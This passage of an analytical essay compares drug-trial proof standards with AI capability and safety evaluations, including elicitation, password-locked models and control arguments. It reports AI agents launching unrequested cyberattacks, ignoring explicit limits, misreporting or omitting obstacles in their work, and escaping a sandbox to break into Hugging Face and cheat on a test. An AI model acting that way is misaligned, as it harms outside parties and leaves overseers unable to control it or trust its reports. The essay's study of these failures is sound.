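The rules for doing so come from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), through which American, European and Japanese regulators agree on common standards. Under its guideline E14, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a company typically gives the new drug to healthy volunteers, if possible at several times the largest normal dose, and compares their QT intervals, corrected for heart rate, with those measured on a placebo. The drug passes if the top of the confidence range for its largest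 average effect is below 10 milliseconds. ICH chose this limit because drugs that lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not seem to cause the heart-rhythm disturbance, and keeping the top of the range below 10 gives reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5.

Researchers also give volunteers a drug already known to lengthen the interval by about five milliseconds, often the antibiotic moxifloxacin. This is the positive control. If the study misses the known drug's effect, it could have missed the new drug's effect too. Three invented studies show how the two comparisons work together:

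| New drug: estimate (top of range) | Known drug: estimate (bottom of range) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms (6 ms) | 5 ms (3 ms) | The new drug passes |
| 2 ms (6 ms) | 1 ms (−2 ms) | None, because the study could not detect even the known drug |
| 7 ms (11 ms) | 5 ms (3 ms) | The new drug needs closer study |

The new drug has the same result in the top two rows, so without the known drug, nobody could tell the good study from the useless one.

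The known drug's effect also has to be about the right size, because a study that can detect a large effect may still miss a small one. FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2008) warns that if the drug's effect is too large, the study's ability to detect an effect of five milliseconds may be in doubt.

A drug that fails the test isn't banned, but its maker has to monitor patients' hearts more closely in later trials. Since 2015, companies have been able to leave out the known drug if they have tested the new one at a high enough multiple of its usual dose, because a drug with no effect at a very high dose is unlikely to have one at a normal dose.

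### Whether AI tests set a margin

Frontier developers also set limits, but mostly in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology refers to "meaningful" help for a novice, without specifying what test score would be too high.

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues comes closer to the drug rules, because it sets the pass mark at the score of a cybersecurity apprentice. But its example of a finished claim, that the model "did not score higher than" the apprentices' baseline, makes no allowance for luck.

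Suppose apprentices solve 40% of the exercises, and non-experts with the model's help succeed in 34 of 100 attempts. The top of the 95% range for the non-experts is about 43%, so the developer has not shown that they do worse than the apprentices. With 136 successes in 400 attempts, the success rate is still 34%, but the top of the range is about 39%, which would pass. With three successes in ten attempts, the developer could not exclude a true rate of 60%. The apprentices' 40% is also an estimate, so a careful developer would test enough apprentices too.

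A regulator could already require the developer to choose the exercises, the pass mark and the number of attempts before testing, and could then judge the model by the top of the range. A cursory test would then count against the developer, as a small trial counted against a drug company.

A margin on test scores is less ambitious than a numerical limit on overall risk, and Goemans and colleagues decline to set such a limit. The ten milliseconds in the heart test aren't a death rate either, but doctors have long experience linking the QT interval to dangerous rhythms. Nobody has comparable records linking scores on hacking exercises to damage from real attacks. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, limiting the chance that a system causes a catastrophe while in use to 0.1%, with lower limits for worse catastrophes, but no set of exercises can measure that chance directly.

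### Weak elicitation

Even a well-chosen margin accounts only for chance, not for testers' failure to bring out the model's best performance. A model's score depends heavily on what the testers do with it, whereas a volunteer in a drug trial only has to swallow the drug for the body to react.

In an invented example, a model solves 12% of the exercises when testers simply ask it to. It solves 25% when they give it a web browser and other tools, and 38% after they spend weeks improving its scaffolding. After fine-tuning, it solves 46%. Each figure is accurate, but only the last exceeds the 40% pass mark. A developer that stopped at 38% could have repeated the test until the margin of error was tiny and still wrongly concluded that the model was below the pass mark.

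A test score is a lower limit on what a model can do, but ruling out a hazard requires an upper limit. Repeating the test reduces the uncertainty around the lower limit without establishing an upper one.

Goemans and colleagues say that testers facing a sophisticated threat should ideally stop only when no known method is likely to bring a large improvement. Testers should also watch public rankings of AI agents to learn what other people are doing with similar models. But the rankings leave out methods that people keep secret, and nobody can try a method that hasn't been invented yet.

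A lower pass mark helps with this. If the developer sets it at 20% instead of 40%, attackers would have to at least double a passing model's score after release to reach the apprentices' level. But a lower mark will also fail more models that are harmless, as any strict test would.

### What could stand in for the known drug

A positive control would show whether the testers' methods can reveal a dangerous ability when a model has one. Human experts could serve as a partial control. If they can solve the exercises, a model's failure isn't due to a broken exercise or a faulty scoring program. But their success doesn't show that the testers know how to get a model to perform well.

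A model already known to have a dangerous ability would be a better test of a laboratory's methods. Testers have had one for cyberattacks since September 2026, because OpenAI has said that its model GPT-6 Astra reaches the company's highest cyber threshold. If a laboratory's methods fail to show that Astra is dangerous, a reassuring result from those methods is no evidence that another model is safe. Astra may be so capable, though, that even weak methods would detect the danger. A model only just above the threshold would be a harder test.

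This approach doesn't work for an ability that no available model has. In that case, researchers can build a password-locked model, which is a copy of a model trained to perform well at a difficult but harmless task only when the request contains a secret password. A second team then tries to bring out the hidden skill without the password. If the team recovers only half of it, its test results for other models probably understate their abilities too. The researchers can also set the strength of the hidden skill close to the threshold. However, a skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to recover than one that nobody has discovered.

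Testers can also do the equivalent of giving a drug at several times its normal dose. They can remove the model's refusals, give it hints from experts, and let it work for much longer than a real attacker could. If the model still falls far short of the pass mark, the developer has a better reason to think that it will also fail for someone with fewer resources.

### How inability arguments have fared

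These methods can help a developer only if the model actually lacks the dangerous capability. Since 2025 the leading developers have had to abandon inability arguments for one hazard after another.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, its announcement, says Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic could not clearly rule this out, although it had done so for earlier models. It therefore made the model's weights harder to steal and added programs to block dangerous answers about such weapons.

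Anthropic was applying the drug-law principle that missing evidence counts against the company. The consequence was milder than in drug law, since Anthropic could still release the model. It was more like the consequence of failing the heart-rhythm test, after which a company has to take extra precautions but can continue.

OpenAI took a similar precaution against cyberattacks in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" cyber level. Six months later it faced the same question about the next level up.

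On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. The company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert views and tests from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the preliminary evidence on Astra had made the company's work on monitoring and containing models during training more urgent.

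By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and no longer had any doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI first could not rule out a hazard, and 25 days later it found that the hazard was present. A company that acts only once it has found a hazard has to finish its tests before it takes any precautions. OpenAI acted when it could not rule the hazard out, and the model was already a risk then to the company's own systems and to anyone its agents might attack.

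A British government test later in the month shows how easily a small number of runs can miss dangerous behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute gave a pre-release version of Astra tasks in a simulated computer network, with OpenAI's programs for blocking cyberattacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, through software that those targets relied on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3% of runs.

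If the institute had run each model ten times, it would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one such attack by Astra and a 48% chance of seeing one by GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester might easily have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol does not make such attacks. By the rule of three, excluding a rate of 6.3% takes about 48 runs without an attack. Even then, the result would apply only to that simulated network and the tasks the institute chose.

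### From inability to safeguards

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. That rating meant OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, so it argued that its safeguards would prevent them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) told users that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber features.

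This is a control argument, which Clymer and colleagues point out has much the same structure as an inability argument. A red team looks for ways round the safeguards, and the developer has to show that attackers won't find better ones. The developer still has to prove an absence, in this case the absence of a way through the defences.

Developers have some advantages in proving that their safeguards work. They can run automated attacks on the safeguards around the clock, watch for attempts to get round them after release, and repair any gap they find. They could not do this for an ability the model had learnt in training. But a jailbreak can do harm before the company notices it, and the safeguards give no protection if someone steals the model's weights.

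Several layers of protection may also be weaker than they look. If three safeguards each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets through all three. If the same attacks defeat all three, one in 100 gets through. A developer that tests each layer separately won't learn which case is closer to the truth.

Strict safeguards also block some honest users, and OpenAI warned that Astra's might mistakenly flag legitimate work. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a screening program catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Many of the legitimate requests blocked would come from programmers trying to repair the same flaws that attackers exploit. Giving the full model only to a small group of known testers reduces this problem,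 but defenders outside the group can't use it.

OpenAI also designed its safeguards to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own, according to Axios. Choosing trustworthy customers doesn't reduce that risk. The British test found this behaviour in a model whose safeguards were partly switched off, so the result doesn't show how often the released version would act this way, but it does show that the remaining safeguards address a real risk.

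Developers still use inability arguments for some thresholds. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports this judgment but also acknowledges that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic's remaining claim is narrower than the one it gave up in 2025, and harder to check. A tester can compare a novice's progress with that of other novices. To test whether a model helps experts create a weapon that nobody has made before, the tester would need such experts, a harmless task of similar difficulty, and a way to know what those experts could have done without the model. No model that has crossed this threshold is available as a positive control, so Anthropic's judgement depends on how well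 its testers drew out the model's abilities.

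## Whether either proof covers the harms the other is meant to prevent

If either proof also covered the harms that the other is meant to prevent, a government could require just one and spare developers the second. Four hypothetical products show how well that would work. One program takes accurate notes at meetings. A hiring tool picks candidates no better than chance, but can't help anyone make a weapon or attack a computer. A security model finds software flaws for programmers to repair, and would find the same flaws for a criminal. A network agent, sold to do repairs unsupervised, leaves half of them unfinished and sometimes breaks into other companies' computers while looking for a shortcut.

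| Product | Does it work? | Is it hazardous? | Would proof of efficacy stop it? | Would hazard exclusion stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hiring tool | No | Only to people who are judged by it | Yes | No |
| Security model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Network agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The notes program passes under either rule, but its developer has to pay for the tests, and reviewers make mistakes. If each review wrongly rejects one in ten good products, and the mistakes are independent, the two reviews together would reject 19 of every 100 good products.

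The hiring tool resembles Epic's sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Testing the model for weapons or cyberattack risks would not have revealed those misses.

Thalidomide belongs with the security model, because proof that it helped adults sleep would not have revealed the birth defects it caused. A hazard test would have revealed them only if someone had thought to check for harm in pregnancy.

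Either rule would stop the network agent, but the efficacy rule would do so only because the agent doesn't finish its repairs. The developer can train it to finish them and apply again. If the training doesn't also end the break-ins, the efficacy rule will allow the release of an agent that still breaks in and is more capable than the version it blocked.

### One score, two readings

The security model is hard to judge because the same ability makes it both useful and dangerous. If it scores high at finding flaws, a customer would be right to conclude that it is worth buying, and an examiner looking for hazards would be right to conclude that it may be too dangerous to sell.

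OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities as both an achievement and a risk when it released the model in September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, alongside the model's achievements in mathematics. In its safety overview, OpenAI gave the model's cyber abilities as the reason for stronger protections.

A British test of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, can also be read as evidence of either usefulness or danger. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a *Guardian* report. The model obtained the administrator's encrypted password in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. A firm that pays consultants to break into its network and report the weaknesses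 would find that inexpensive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which thought the simulated network was probably better defended than many real ones, urged organisations to review their defences immediately. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and the network had no security staff watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a real company.

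The safeguards reduce the benefit along with the hazard. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed browser flaws in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also made the new model refuse more requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company admits it is less useful than the old model for permitted security work. A regulator who wanted both proofs would have to test whether the model works with the safeguards on, as customers get it, and whether it is dangerous with them off, in case attackers get round them.

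The two proofs also depend on opposite ends of the same 95% range. Suppose a regulator divides people's success rate with a model by their success rate without it, and will not tolerate a doubling at a dangerous task. The lower end of the range for that ratio must be above 1 to show a benefit, and the upper end must be below 2 to exclude the hazard.

| 95% range for the ratio | Has the developer shown a benefit? | Has it excluded a doubling? |
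|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.3 to 3.0 | Yes | No |
| 0.8 to 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.7 to 2.6 | No | No |

A developer hopes for the top row, where the model helps enough to be worth buying but not enough to be alarming. The bottom row is typical of a trial that was too small.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The bottom row also resembles the result of a real experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual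 safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Nobody taught the participants what to do. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

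With only nine successes in total, chance could hide a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned before the trial. It estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These results suggest a modest benefit, but analyses chosen after a disappointing main result are weaker evidence than the planned one.

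A company selling an AI laboratory tutor could not use this trial to prove that its product works, because the tutor might make success on a typical task about a quarter less likely. A developer could not use the trial to rule out a large increase in danger either. Without AI, about 66 in every 1,000 beginners would complete the core tasks, and with AI, about 172 would at the top of the range.

Hong and colleagues say that their estimate probably rules out gains above 2.6-fold on a typical task. The developer would therefore have met a threefold limit but not a twofold one. Nobody had set a limit beforehand, so a regulator who chose one after seeing the result could reach either verdict.

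A larger trial could satisfy both examiners. Confirming a rise from 6.6% to 9.3%, or about 1.4-fold, would take roughly 1,500 people in each group, by the formula used for the advice line. If AI made no difference, ruling out a doubling would take about 87 successes, by the formula for the heart trials, and therefore around 1,300 people in total. Either trial would be a huge undertaking because each person would spend 156 hours in a laboratory.

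Even then, the tutor company would need to test ordinary beginners using the product as they normally would, while a hazard examiner would need people who work as hard as a determined attacker and get as much out of the model. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or assuming that it holds for newer models. But they also supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attempt would be harder.

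This evidence would not be enough for a developer that had to show a benefit or rule out a doubling, or for a government that had to show that the model was dangerous.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

The two proofs overlap most for agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A company that asks an agent to tidy its accounts doesn't want it to email customers or copy files to an outside service without permission. An agent that does either is unfit for the job and may also harm people outside the company.

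OpenAI had planned to release such a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and gave up less often, but was worse at keeping to users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* adds that it sometimes misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

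Whether an efficacy trial would have caught the fault depends on the endpoint. In a hypothetical comparison, an old agent finishes 80 of 100 tasks and exceeds its permissions in two of those 80. A new agent finishes 90 and exceeds its permissions in 15 of them. The new agent scores higher, 90 to 80, if the testers count all finished tasks, but lower, 75 to 78, if they count only tasks finished within the agent's permissions. The testers would have to check the agent's actions themselves, because an agent that misreports its actions can make either count wrong.

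A test of dangerous abilities alone would not have settled whether to release the newer model. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber abilities it rated Critical, and it held the newer model back because of how that model behaved. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, the trustworthiness argument failed because OpenAI could not rely on a capable model to do what the company intended.

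GPT-6 Astra had shown similar behaviour in the British simulations of supply-chain attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some runs it continued attacking after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside its permission and did it anyway. The testers had not used OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have guessed it was in a simulation. Even so, an agent that ignores an explicit limit has failed to do the task as instructed, as well as failing the safety test.

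OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. A customer who reads such a report may think a job is finished when it isn't, and a safety team may not notice that an agent got stuck and started to improvise. OpenAI judged this fault acceptable in GPT-6.2 and the faults in GPT-6.1 unacceptable, and no outside body had to agree with either decision.

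### Harm before release

A company can refuse to release a badly behaved model and still do harm while testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models, running as agents, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

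The agents also failed at their assignment. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had solved the task. It did not, so the break-in added nothing to their scores.

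A rule on release, such as the one Hinton proposes, would not have applied to this event, because nobody was seeking to release the research model. Even a test of a customer version might have shown little danger, since OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into systems during this exercise could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

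The break-in also happened during the kind of test that a hazard rule would require. Testers reduce a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, which makes the test more informative and more dangerous. A law that required more of these tests without specifying how to run them could cause more incidents.

Drug law has dealt with a similar problem. After Merrell gave thalidomide to thousands of patients without approval, the 1962 Act set rules for experiments as well as sales. Rules for AI tests could require developers to isolate the models, monitor them and stop the test if something goes wrong. OpenAI says that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running on these tests. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed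 to act on several earlier signs.

Monitoring helps only if somebody responds quickly. On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

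Other laws can apply after such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence from the Hugging Face break-in. The order may lead to penalties, but it does not help the company whose systems the agents entered.

### Everyday failures and rare disasters

Critics of hazard testing worry that it draws attention away from ordinary products that don't work, and the AI Now Institute complains that such products are neglected. California's law on frontier models fits this complaint because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm from a single incident. The definition would not cover a chatbot that persuaded 5,000 people, in separate conversations, to put off urgent treatment.

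Developers do test for some everyday failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health and on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Those sections fill about three pages, compared with about 50 for the sections on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, and the design of the health tests is a better reason for concern. The tests are benchmarks, one of them with simulated users, and in Bean's study simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare.

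The evidence therefore supports the critics' claim that efficacy gets less attention, but not their suggestion that hazard testing is the reason. American regulators were clearing medical devices without trials of patient outcomes long before anyone tested chatbots for hacking ability. The European Union put accuracy requirements for hiring tools and hazard tests for frontier models in the same Act. Ending the hazard tests would not lead to efficacy trials unless somebody also required them.

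People who put hazards first reply, correctly, that efficacy trials are too small to reveal rare disasters. Suppose an advice line's AI assistant gives fatally wrong advice in one call in 10,000. A trial with 900 calls in the AI group would have only about a 9% chance of including such a call. If the advice line then used the assistant for a million calls a year, about 100 callers a year would receive the fatal advice. A larger trial could find that problem, but not the danger of deliberate misuse, because the nurses who volunteer for a trial don't try to use the assistant to cause harm, such as starting an epidemic.

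The reply is much weaker for frequent faults. GPT-5.6 Sol launched unrequested attacks in 6.3% of runs in the British simulation. A fault that common would appear in about 57 runs of a 900-run efficacy trial, and the testers would see it if they recorded what the agent did while working on the task.
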